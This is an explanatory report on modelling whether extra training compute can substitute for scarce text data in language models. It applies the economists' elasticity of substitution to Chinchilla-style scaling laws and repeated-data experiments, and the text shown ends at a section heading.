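# Substituting compute for data in models of AI progress

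## What does it mean for compute to substitute for data?

Developers train a language model, a program that predicts text, by running a large body of writing through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training uses two main inputs, computing power ("compute") and data. Forecasters of AI progress usually project the growth of these inputs and estimate the capability that will result. This is fairly easy while both inputs grow together, because past models show how much such growth has improved capability. It is harder when compute grows without more data, because forecasters then need a rule for what the extra compute achieves, and they disagree about that rule.

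Training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. Firms can buy more chips and run them for longer, but they can't order more human writing in the same way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from 2024 that web text grows 1.03 times a year, while the compute for pre-training (the main phase of training, on general text) grows 4 times a year. Five years at those rates would multiply compute by about 1,000 and text by about 1.16. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, with figures from a 2024 revision) estimates that web text grows between 0 and 10% a year, and reports that training datasets had been growing 2.4 times a year. If those trends continued, the paper expected developers to be using all the available public text by some point between 2026 and 2032. Its estimate of the stock is very uncertain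 (130 to 2,100 trillion tokens on the indexed web), but faster growth of the web would not delay that point by much. The paper calculates that raising the web's growth from 10% to 20% a year would make the stock after a decade larger by about the same factor as datasets grew in one year.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count, N, measures its size. The model processes text as tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3.43, for instance, means the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 31 on (geometric) average. Text is never fully predictable, so some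 loss will always remain. The reducible loss is the part that more parameters or more data can remove.

Unique data, U, counts each distinct token once, while tokens processed, D, counts every token the model trains on, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass through the unique data, so four epochs on a billion unique tokens make D equal to four billion. Too many epochs lead to overfitting, where the model's predictions keep improving on the training text but get worse on new text.

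Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a simple approximation ties it to the other quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) applies this rule to BERT large, an early language model. For 303.4 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens, the rule gives about 6 × 10^18 operations. Ten passes through the same text would take ten times as many operations, about 6 × 10^19, without adding any new tokens.

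### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such processes with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. An isoquant is the set of combinations that give the same output, here all the pairs of compute and data that end at the same loss. A developer who uses less data has to add compute to stay on the same isoquant. The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of compute that makes up for one lost token, and it equals the marginal product of data divided by the marginal product of compute.

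*The Elasticity of Substitution*, a chapter of the textbook *Agricultural Production Economics*, illustrates the two extremes of substitution with farm examples. If a farm has one tractor and one driver, adding only a second driver or only a second tractor gets no more work done, so the isoquants are right angles. At the other extreme, corn from the farmer's own field and corn of the same quality from a neighbor replace each other at a constant rate when fed to steers, so the isoquants are straight lines.

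Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, gives the position as a number without units:

σ = (percentage change in C/U) ÷ (percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution)

with both changes small and taken along one isoquant. If σ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the ratio of compute to data goes with a 2% rise in the compute that each further lost token costs. If σ is 2, the cost rises by only half a percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements in the sense used here, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes.

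In general σ can vary from point to point. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") assumes that it does not:

Y = A × [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × U^ρ]^(k/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is a scale factor, a is the weight on compute, k governs returns to scale and ρ governs substitution. The marginal rate of substitution works out as ((1 − a)/a) × (C/U)^(1 − ρ). A 1% rise in C/U therefore raises it by (1 − ρ)%, which gives σ = 1/(1 − ρ). (Some texts, the farm chapter among them, write ρ with the opposite sign.)

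Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, derives the limiting cases. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and output depends only on the scarcer input, because the inputs are used in fixed proportions, as with a tractor and its driver. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs, C^a × U^(1 − a) when k is 1. At ρ = 1, the inputs add up, σ is infinite, and they are perfect substitutes.

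The table shows how much these cases differ when compute and data carry equal weight and both start at 1. It gives the compute needed to hold output constant after a cut in data, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| σ | Half the data | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no amount is enough | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.67 | 2.9 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
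| 0.83 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 81 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The exact figures depend on the equal weights, but the pattern is general. The compute needed to offset a mild data shortage is nearly the same at σ = 0.83 as at σ = 1, but for a severe shortage it differs by a factor of eight. When σ is below 1, every isoquant also has a minimum quantity of data that no amount of compute can replace, and for the same reason output has a ceiling when data stays fixed. The word "complements" therefore covers everything from total dependence on data to cases where fairly little extra compute makes up for a moderate shortage. It is also hard to distinguish values of σ with an experiment that covers only small shortages, even when the difference matters a great deal over a decade in which compute and data grow at different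 rates.

### Why the measure of output does not matter

A forecaster may prefer to measure output by a benchmark score or economic value instead of loss. The value of σ is the same for all three, provided each is a strictly increasing (or strictly decreasing) function of the others. Suppose value V is a function g of output Y. The isoquants for V are the same curves as those for Y, and only the output level assigned to each curve changes. An extra unit of compute changes V by g′ times its effect on Y, and an extra token changes V by g′ times its own effect. The factor g′ cancels from the ratio of these effects, so the marginal rate of substitution is unchanged at every point, and so is σ.

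Returns to scale do depend on the labels. Doubling both inputs of the CES function multiplies output by 2^k, so k = 1.3 gives a factor of about 2.5 and k = 0.3 a factor of about 1.2, while σ is 1/(1 − ρ) in both cases. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) set returns to scale at 1.3 and, separately, ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. They accept that each further reduction in loss gets harder as models grow, but they chose returns to scale above 1 because they argue that economic value rises more than proportionally as models cross thresholds such as learning to code. Both numbers are calibration choices, not statistical estimates. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) also reports returns to scale and σ separately, for computer-vision models. It finds diminishing returns to scale in the large majority of the configurations it examines, but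 this does not determine σ.

The cancellation requires that compute and data affect the score or the value only through the loss. Two models with the same loss might still differ on a benchmark, perhaps because one processed the same text twenty times. Loss and benchmark score would then have different isoquants and could have different elasticities. Kim and colleagues found that their ensembles with lower loss also did better on three standard benchmarks, which gives the condition some support, though only for small models.

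### Three pairs of inputs

Relabeling the output doesn't change σ, but redefining an input generally does. Replacing compute with its square root, or tokens processed with unique tokens, changes the shape of the isoquants. An elasticity therefore applies to a particular pair of inputs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* calculates separate elasticities for data and training steps, training steps and model size, and data and model size. Discussions of language models often conflate three other pairs.

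Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss, in most cases from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A small model trained on many tokens can match a larger one trained on fewer. The compute-optimal ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter in the 2022 Chinchilla study, is the point on the isoquant where total compute is lowest. The elasticity between parameters and tokens indicates how much extra compute a developer needs to depart from that ratio, assuming there is enough fresh text for the whole training run.

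Pairing compute (C) with tokens processed (D) differs from pairing parameters with tokens, because tokens are already a component of compute. Doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples C, so a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is not a fixed ratio of tokens to compute. With compute held constant, processing more tokens also means using a smaller model. At the compute-optimal point, the benefit of the last token exactly offsets the harm from the lost parameters, so extra tokens help only if compute also increases. Zhang and Zhang base their case for complementarity on a loss formula with one term for compute and one for data, where the usual scaling law has a term for parameters instead of compute. This change is easy to miss, and a value of σ from one formula cannot simply be used in the other.

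Compute and unique data (C and U) are the pair that matters for forecasts. A developer can always process more tokens by repeating text, so only unique data can run out. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), for example, the compute budget is enough to process 1 trillion tokens, but the dataset holds only 50 billion, so the baseline model goes through it 20 times. An isoquant for C and U shows the least compute needed to reach a given loss with each amount of unique text, using whatever method works best. Extra compute can go into more epochs, a bigger model, several models whose predictions the developer averages, or generating synthetic text. The elasticity therefore depends partly on which methods researchers have found, and a scaling law fitted to single passes over fresh text is not enough to estimate it.

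### The two views

Most writers lean toward either complementarity or substitution, but in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) see signs of both in the industry and regard the elasticities as empirically undetermined.

On the first view, data limits progress. Zhang and Zhang argue that compute cannot extract information a dataset does not contain, so with data fixed the loss settles at a floor. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that when text is scarce, extra compute only allows more passes over the same tokens, and earlier experiments found that gains diminish rapidly after about four passes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the true limiting factor, with acute shortages in fields such as mathematics, medicine and high-quality code. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that synthetic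 text can replace human text: nobody can verify its quality in open-ended domains, and it lacks the diversity of human language. In the strictest version of this view, σ is zero, and the growth of data determines the pace of progress however fast compute grows.

On the second view, extra compute can make up for missing data, though each further cut in data takes more compute to offset. This requires σ to be far enough above zero for the surplus compute to be useful, but not above 1. Supporters can point out that the data-to-compute ratios of past models come from a time when text was plentiful and developers had little reason to use less of it. Similarly, farmers barely changed their mix of inputs when fuel prices rose steeply in the 1970s and early 1980s. *The Elasticity of Substitution* notes that this could mean either that fuel has almost no substitutes or that substitution takes more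 than a few years. Kim and colleagues tested substitution directly in language models by holding the training text at 200 million tokens and adding compute. Under the ordinary recipe, more epochs or more parameters eventually made the loss worse. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, and with averaging over several separately trained models, the loss kept falling. They estimate that even with infinite compute, the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of the improved one. That limit is an extrapolation, and 200 million tokens is about one fifty-thousandth of the largest datasets that Villalobos and colleagues describe.

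## Does the Chinchilla law imply fixed proportions?

The view that data and compute must grow together rests mainly on a study by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a developer with a given amount of training compute should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter and trained a model called Chinchilla to test that ratio. If the ratio were a technical requirement, σ would be zero. But the study also gives a formula for the loss at any combination of model size and amount of text, which implies that compute can replace some of the text. Replacing a little text takes little extra compute, replacing more takes far more, and beyond a certain limit no amount of compute is enough.

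### The experiments and the law

The Chinchilla team trained over 400 transformers (the standard design for language models), ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run completed a full pass through its dataset, so the number of tokens processed always equaled the number of unique tokens.

They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and fitted a parabola to the losses to locate the best size. This is the isoFLOP method, after FLOP, a common abbreviation for one arithmetic operation. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

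L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. In these runs more steps always meant more fresh text, so the fit can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text.

Minimizing this loss for a given C = 6ND gives the compute-optimal path:

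N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

The three methods give values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This contradicted the standard advice of the time, which came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and was based on an estimate of 0.73. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models. As a result, losses measured partway through a run looked worse than those from a short run whose schedule had run to the end.

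DeepMind tested the Chinchilla law by comparing two models trained with the same compute. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### Corrections to the constants and to the method

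The Chinchilla paper's formula did not agree with its advice. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research organization Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the training runs from the coordinates and colors of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. It then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
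|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

One cause was that the original paper rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Stopping early also explains the paper's extremely narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

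The corrected constants agree with the other two methods. For Gopher's compute budget, they give an optimal model of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the real Chinchilla. At that point the model-size term adds 0.081 to the loss and the data term adds 0.077, on top of an E of 1.82. The exponents, which matter most for σ, are fairly well determined, but B is uncertain, with a standard error more than half its size.

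The isoFLOP method gives wrong answers even on artificial data without noise, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. When α and β differ, the curve of loss against model size is lopsided, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola misses the true optimum. The error grows if the experimenter samples a wide range of model sizes or centers the range badly. When they applied the method to published runs from Meta's Llama 3 models, it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. They estimate that this error would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million, at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model.

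### The case for fixed proportions

Even with these corrections, compute and data keep a fairly stable relation on the compute-optimal path. Because a and b are both near 0.5, quadrupling compute means roughly doubling both parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on two other datasets, one of web text and one of code. Their largest isoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 operations, yet the rule correctly predicted which of two models would be better at about 190 times that budget, which is a reason to take the rule seriously.

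Compute-optimal training also requires a very large amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. If developers had to keep to these proportions, useful compute could grow only with the square of the data. With web text growing 3% a year, useful compute would grow about 6% a year, and a developer who bought four times as much compute would get no benefit from most of it.

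This argument's weakness is that it uses only the compute-optimal points. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute and treated text as free. The resulting path of model sizes and token counts describes what developers should do under that assumption, so forecasters can't use it to predict what happens to a developer who runs short of text.

### Why the last token is worth nothing at the optimum

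At fixed compute, training on 1% more tokens requires a 1% cut in parameters. The extra tokens lower the data term of the loss by an amount proportional to βB/D^β, and the cut raises the parameter term by an amount proportional to αA/N^α. These changes are equal on the Chinchilla path, so the marginal value of data there is zero when compute is fixed.

At the optimum, however, a small increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether the developer uses it all for parameters or divides it between parameters and new text, because both reduce the loss equally per unit of compute. Under fixed proportions, the same increase would not lower the loss at all without new data.

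Keeping the text unchanged makes a noticeable difference only with larger increases in compute. If both exponents are 0.35, close to the corrected values, doubling compute with the text unchanged removes 10.8% of the reducible loss, compared with 11.4% when the text grows as well. Ten times the compute removes 28%, compared with 33%. The gap widens beyond that because, with the text unchanged, more compute can remove at most half of the reducible loss.

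The optimum is also quite flat. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Similarly, the bias that Czech and colleagues found led to choosing 60% too many tokens but wasted only 6.5% of the compute (about 7% with the simplified exponents of 0.35). The best ratio is therefore hard to measure precisely, and moderate departures from it waste little compute.

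Putting a price on text changes the ratio of tokens to parameters, even with the same technology. Suppose a developer seeking the cheapest way to reach a given loss paid as much for its training text as for its compute. With exponents of 0.35, it would use 2.3 times fewer tokens than on the Chinchilla path and 1.4 times as much compute. It would train on about 3 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

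### The elasticity between parameters and tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues did not calculate an elasticity of substitution. This derivation and the next are the report's own. Both use the quantity

m = (βB/D^β) ÷ (αA/N^α)

which compares the benefit of 1% more tokens with the benefit of 1% more parameters. It equals 1 at the compute-optimal point and rises as text becomes scarcer.

Suppose a developer gives up 1% of its tokens and stays on the same isoquant. It then needs m% more parameters, so the ratio N/D rises by (1 + m)%. The marginal rate of substitution, the number of parameters that make up for one lost token, is βB × N^(1+α) ÷ (αA × D^(1+β)). The lost tokens raise it by (1 + β)% and the added parameters raise it by another (1 + α)m%. Dividing the first change by the second gives

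σ between N and D = (1 + m) ÷ (1 + β + (1 + α)m)

The elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens, σ, always lies between 1/(1 + β) and 1/(1 + α). With the corrected constants, these limits are 0.73 and 0.74, so σ is about 0.74 almost everywhere. Parameters and tokens are therefore complements, but σ is well above 0, the value for fixed proportions.

### The elasticity between compute and tokens

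Substituting N = C/(6D) puts the law in terms of compute and tokens:

L = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β

A developer that gives up 1% of its tokens still needs m% more parameters, but it trains them on 1% fewer tokens. Compute therefore rises by only (m − 1)%, and the ratio C/D rises by m%. The compute that makes up for one lost token is (C/D) × (m − 1). As the developer moves along the isoquant, C/D rises by m%, and m itself rises by (β + αm)%, which raises m − 1 by m(β + αm)/(m − 1) percent. The total change in the marginal rate is the sum of the two, and dividing m by that sum gives

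σ between C and D = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 1 + β + αm)

At the compute-optimal point m is 1 and σ is 0. As text becomes scarcer, σ rises toward 1/(1 + α), or about 0.74.

σ is 0 at the Chinchilla optimum, but this does not imply fixed proportions. Under fixed proportions, making up for a lost token would take infinite compute, whereas at the optimum it takes no extra compute. σ is 0 there because it depends on the percentage change in this compute requirement, and any rise from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms. The elasticity at that single point is therefore a poor guide to how hard substitution is, which has to be measured by moving along the isoquant.

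### A worked example

Suppose α and β are both 0.35 and a developer starts at the optimum, with 20 tokens per parameter. The data and model-size terms then contribute equally to the reducible loss. If the developer divides the number of tokens by k, the data term grows by a factor of k^0.35, so the model-size term must shrink to (2 − k^0.35) times its old value to keep the loss constant. This requires increasing parameters by a factor of (2 − k^0.35)^(−1/0.35), and compute by that factor divided by k.

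| Tokens left | Compute needed | Parameters needed | Tokens per parameter | σ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.004 | 1.1 | 16 | 0.10 |
| Half | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A third | 2.0 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| A quarter | 4.1 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| A fifth | 11 | 57 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| A seventh | about 6,000 | about 42,000 | 0.00007 | 0.74 |
| Less than 1/7.2 | no amount is enough | – | – | – |

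A developer with a tenth less text needs almost no extra compute to reach the same loss, and one with half the text needs 25% more, but further cuts soon raise the requirement steeply. At a 7.2-fold cut, the data term alone equals the entire original reducible loss, so no model, however large, could reach the target. A CES function with a single value of σ, such as the 0.83 in Zhang and Zhang's calibration, can't reproduce both ends of this curve.

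Gopher falls near the middle of the table. Its developer trained it on about 1 token per parameter, unintentionally substituting compute for text. Under the corrected law, its loss equals that of a compute-optimal run with about half its compute and three times its text. This comparison is calculated from the fitted formula, not measured in an experiment, but a developer did actually use Gopher's combination of size and text.

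The evidence for the lower rows is much weaker. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Nobody knows why those runs went so badly. If the pattern is real, the formula underestimates the compute needed when data is severely short, and the true multiplier may be well above 4.1 even in the row for a quarter of the tokens.

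The table may also overstate the compute needed, because it assumes that the developer trains on each token only once. A developer that can repeat its text has more options, and extra options can't raise the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss.

### Other fitted laws give other answers

Kaplan and colleagues had used a different formula for loss in 2020:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

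N_c and D_c are constants, α_N is 0.076 and α_D is 0.103. The outer exponent changes the loss assigned to each isoquant but not its shape, so it doesn't affect σ. The exponents inside the brackets are 0.74 for parameters and 1 for data, so the formula derived above gives a σ between 0.50 and 0.58, well below the σ of 0.74 for the Chinchilla law.

Part of the gap arises because D in these experiments was the size of the dataset, and Kaplan and colleagues let each model train until its loss on new text stopped improving. Their formula therefore relates loss to parameters and unique data, and leaves out compute. For training on fresh text they fitted a second formula, with one term for parameters (exponent 0.077) and one for training steps (exponent 0.76). For a given loss, their recommended number of tokens per step is the same for every model size, so steps can stand in for tokens. The second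 formula gives a σ between 0.57 and 0.93, and about 0.70 at the compute-optimal point. On fresh text, the two papers' elasticities at the optimum are therefore close, even though their estimates of the best ratio differ sharply.

The form of the equation matters even when the data are the same. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of a bigger model does not depend on how much text it trains on, because the two terms simply add. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested this on two large grids of training runs. One was Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, and the other was SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs of their own. They estimated directly from the measured losses how the benefit of extra parameters changes as text is added, and found that it grows. They then added one exponent to the law:

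L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The Chinchilla law is the case k = 1. On these two grids, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The new form helped most where model size and the amount of training text were most out of balance, which is the region that matters for substitution. For SK-Grid models bigger than any in the fit and trained on more text, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

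The exponent k also relabels the output, so it doesn't change σ by itself, but including it changes the fitted values of α and β. The table below applies the formulas from the previous subsections to each set of exponents. The last column gives the largest cut in tokens that compute can offset, which is ((α + β)/α)^(1/β) when the developer starts at the optimum.

| Fit | σ between N and D | Compute for half the tokens | For a quarter | Largest possible cut |
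|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, additive (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.73–0.74 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.1-fold |
| Farseer, additive (Videau and colleagues) | 0.79–0.81 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 14-fold |
| Farseer, with k | 0.72–0.76 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.7-fold |
| SK-Grid, additive | 0.75–0.76 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8.1-fold |
| SK-Grid, with k | 0.58–0.61 | 2.0 | no amount is enough | 2.7-fold |
| Parameters and steps (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.57–0.93 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 23-fold |

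In five of the six fits, compensating for a halving of the text takes 15 to 30% more compute. The largest possible cut in text, however, ranges from 2.7-fold to 23-fold. On both grids, the form that predicts better also makes substitution harder, drastically so on SK-Grid. That one grid shouldn't be given too much weight, because on the original Chinchilla measurements k came out at 0.77 and the extra exponent hardly improved the predictions. Videau and colleagues think that differences in training recipes explain part of the variation between datasets. None of the fits implies fixed proportions, but they are all unreliable for forecasting what happens when compute outgrows text by a factor of hundreds.

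The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies. On the Farseer runs it falls as compute grows, while SK-Grid implies that it rises. When Videau and colleagues extrapolated the Farseer results to 2 × 10^25 operations, the additive law gave about 380 tokens per parameter and their own law gave 20 to 40. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio.

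### Why developers train far past the ratio

Many developers use far more text than the ratio calls for. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models, such as the 8-billion-parameter model, well beyond the compute-optimal point. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 627 billion tokens, when 54 billion would have been compute-optimal. Czech and colleagues note that the largest model in a family still often stays near the ratio.

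The reason is the cost of inference, which means running the finished model for its users. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a given training budget. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a model half the size needs half the compute to run. With exponents of 0.35, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as much text, which takes 1.25 times the training compute. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 1.5 times as many tokens for users as the compute-optimal training run would have used. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did this calculation for both compute and real-world prices in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller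 models for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

These models show that developers do not treat the ratio as binding. However, their developers used more compute and more data to save on parameters, rather than replacing data with compute. Such developers could use less text if it ran short. Someone training a model at half the optimal size could go back to the optimal size and reach the same loss with 60% less text and a fifth less training compute, although the finished model would cost twice as much to run.

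The slack is probably smaller for the most extreme models than the formula implies. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving across the whole range. But scaling laws fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the additional tokens helped at extreme ratios.

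## How far can repeated data stand in for new data?

The simplest way to use extra compute when text runs short is to train on the same text again. In experiments, the first few repeats are almost as good as new text, later ones add less and less, and too many make the model worse. A developer can therefore make up for a moderate shortage with little extra compute, but most of the laws fitted to these experiments imply that no amount of compute can offset cutting unique data by much more than tenfold.

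### What the repetition experiments found

The standard study of repetition is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2023. The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some runs went through their data 1,500 times. Most runs used C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. The team measured loss on text kept out of training.

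One group of runs held compute fixed and varied the amount of unique text. It covered three combinations of model size and total tokens, each trained on eight amounts of unique text, from enough for a single pass down to so little that the model went through it 44 times. The largest models had 8.7 billion parameters and processed 178 billion tokens. Four passes over 44 billion unique tokens gave them a final loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

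Scores on 19 language tasks followed the same pattern. For the smallest of the three combinations, the team trained five copies of each model and rescaled the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The average was 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44. Results were similar on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text.

Another group of runs held the unique text fixed and added compute. With 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters, and its loss was 8.10. The best of the 93 models trained on that text reached a loss of 3.72, using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, and therefore hundreds or thousands of times as much compute. This improvement would have been impossible if compute and data had to be used in fixed proportions. Adding parameters or epochs beyond those of the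 best model made the loss worse.

### From repeats to effective data

To predict the loss of such runs, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the previous one. After the first pass and R repeats, U unique tokens are then worth

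D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

For small δ, this sum is close to a smoother expression with a single constant, R* = (1 − δ)/δ:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

When R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of (1 + R*) × U. The fitted R* is 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table gives the resulting values.

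| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of unique data | Value of one more token, relative to a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters in the same way, on the reasoning that a very large model can't learn more from a small text than a somewhat smaller one. They took the compute-optimal model size for one pass over the unique text, U_N, which is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Parameters beyond that number lose value as they accumulate:

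N′ = U_N + U_N × R_N* × (1 − exp(−R_N/R_N*))

R_N is the number of excess parameters divided by U_N, and the fitted R_N* is 5.3. A model can therefore never be worth more than 6.3 times the compute-optimal size, however large it is. The full law is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353

The team estimated the two saturation constants from 182 runs. The law explains 78% of the variation in loss across these runs, compared with 14% for a law that counts every repeat as new text. It can't describe a loss that rises with more compute, and before fitting, the team removed most runs where that happened. They argued that this limitation matters little in practice, because a developer can stop training early or use a smaller model.

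### Isoquants between compute and unique data

This law also gives the isoquant between compute and unique data. The calculation below is the report's own arithmetic from the published constants.

Suppose a developer starts at the compute-optimal point of a single pass, where the parameter term and the data term of the loss are equal. Its unique text then shrinks by a factor of k. Write n for N′/U_N and d for D′/U, both measured with the smaller dataset. The loss stays the same if

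n^(−0.353) + d^(−0.353) = 2 × k^(−0.353)

and the compute needed, as a multiple of the starting amount, is (1 + R_N) × (1 + R)/k². The table gives the combination of model size and epochs with the lowest compute. The single-pass column uses the same exponents without repetition or saturating parameters, so it differs slightly from the worked example for the Chinchilla law, which rounded the exponents to 0.35.

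| Unique data left | Compute, single pass | Compute, with repeats | Epochs | Model size | σ with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.25 | 1.07 | 2.3 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| A quarter | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| A sixth | 70 | 2.0 | 12 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| An eighth | no amount is enough | 3.7 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| Largest possible cut | 7.1-fold | 9.8-fold | – | – | – |

A developer that loses some of its text can train on the remaining text more times and keep its model about the same size, instead of making up for the loss with a much bigger model. This saves a great deal of compute in a moderate shortage. With a sixth of the original text, the developer needs twice the original compute if it repeats data and 70 times if it doesn't.

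The largest possible cut increases much less, from 7.1-fold to 9.8-fold. Even with infinite compute, d can't exceed 16.4 and n can't exceed 6.3, so the equation gives k = 9.8. A fixed dataset can therefore never give a better loss than a compute-optimal single pass over 9.8 times as much text. That pass would take about 95 times the compute of a compute-optimal pass over the original dataset, so compute growth beyond that level doesn't help a developer without new text or a better method.

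The elasticity of substitution changes along the isoquant, so no CES function has this shape. The elasticity starts at 0, as it does without repeats, rises to about 0.5 around a sixfold cut in unique data, and falls toward 0 as the cut approaches the limit.

A low σ doesn't mean that replacing data takes a lot of extra compute, just as it doesn't at the Chinchilla optimum. At half the data, σ is 0.39 with repeats and 0.44 without them, yet a developer who repeats data needs less compute. A forecaster who knows only σ at one point could therefore wrongly conclude that training without repeats needs less compute.

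### Is the tenfold limit real?

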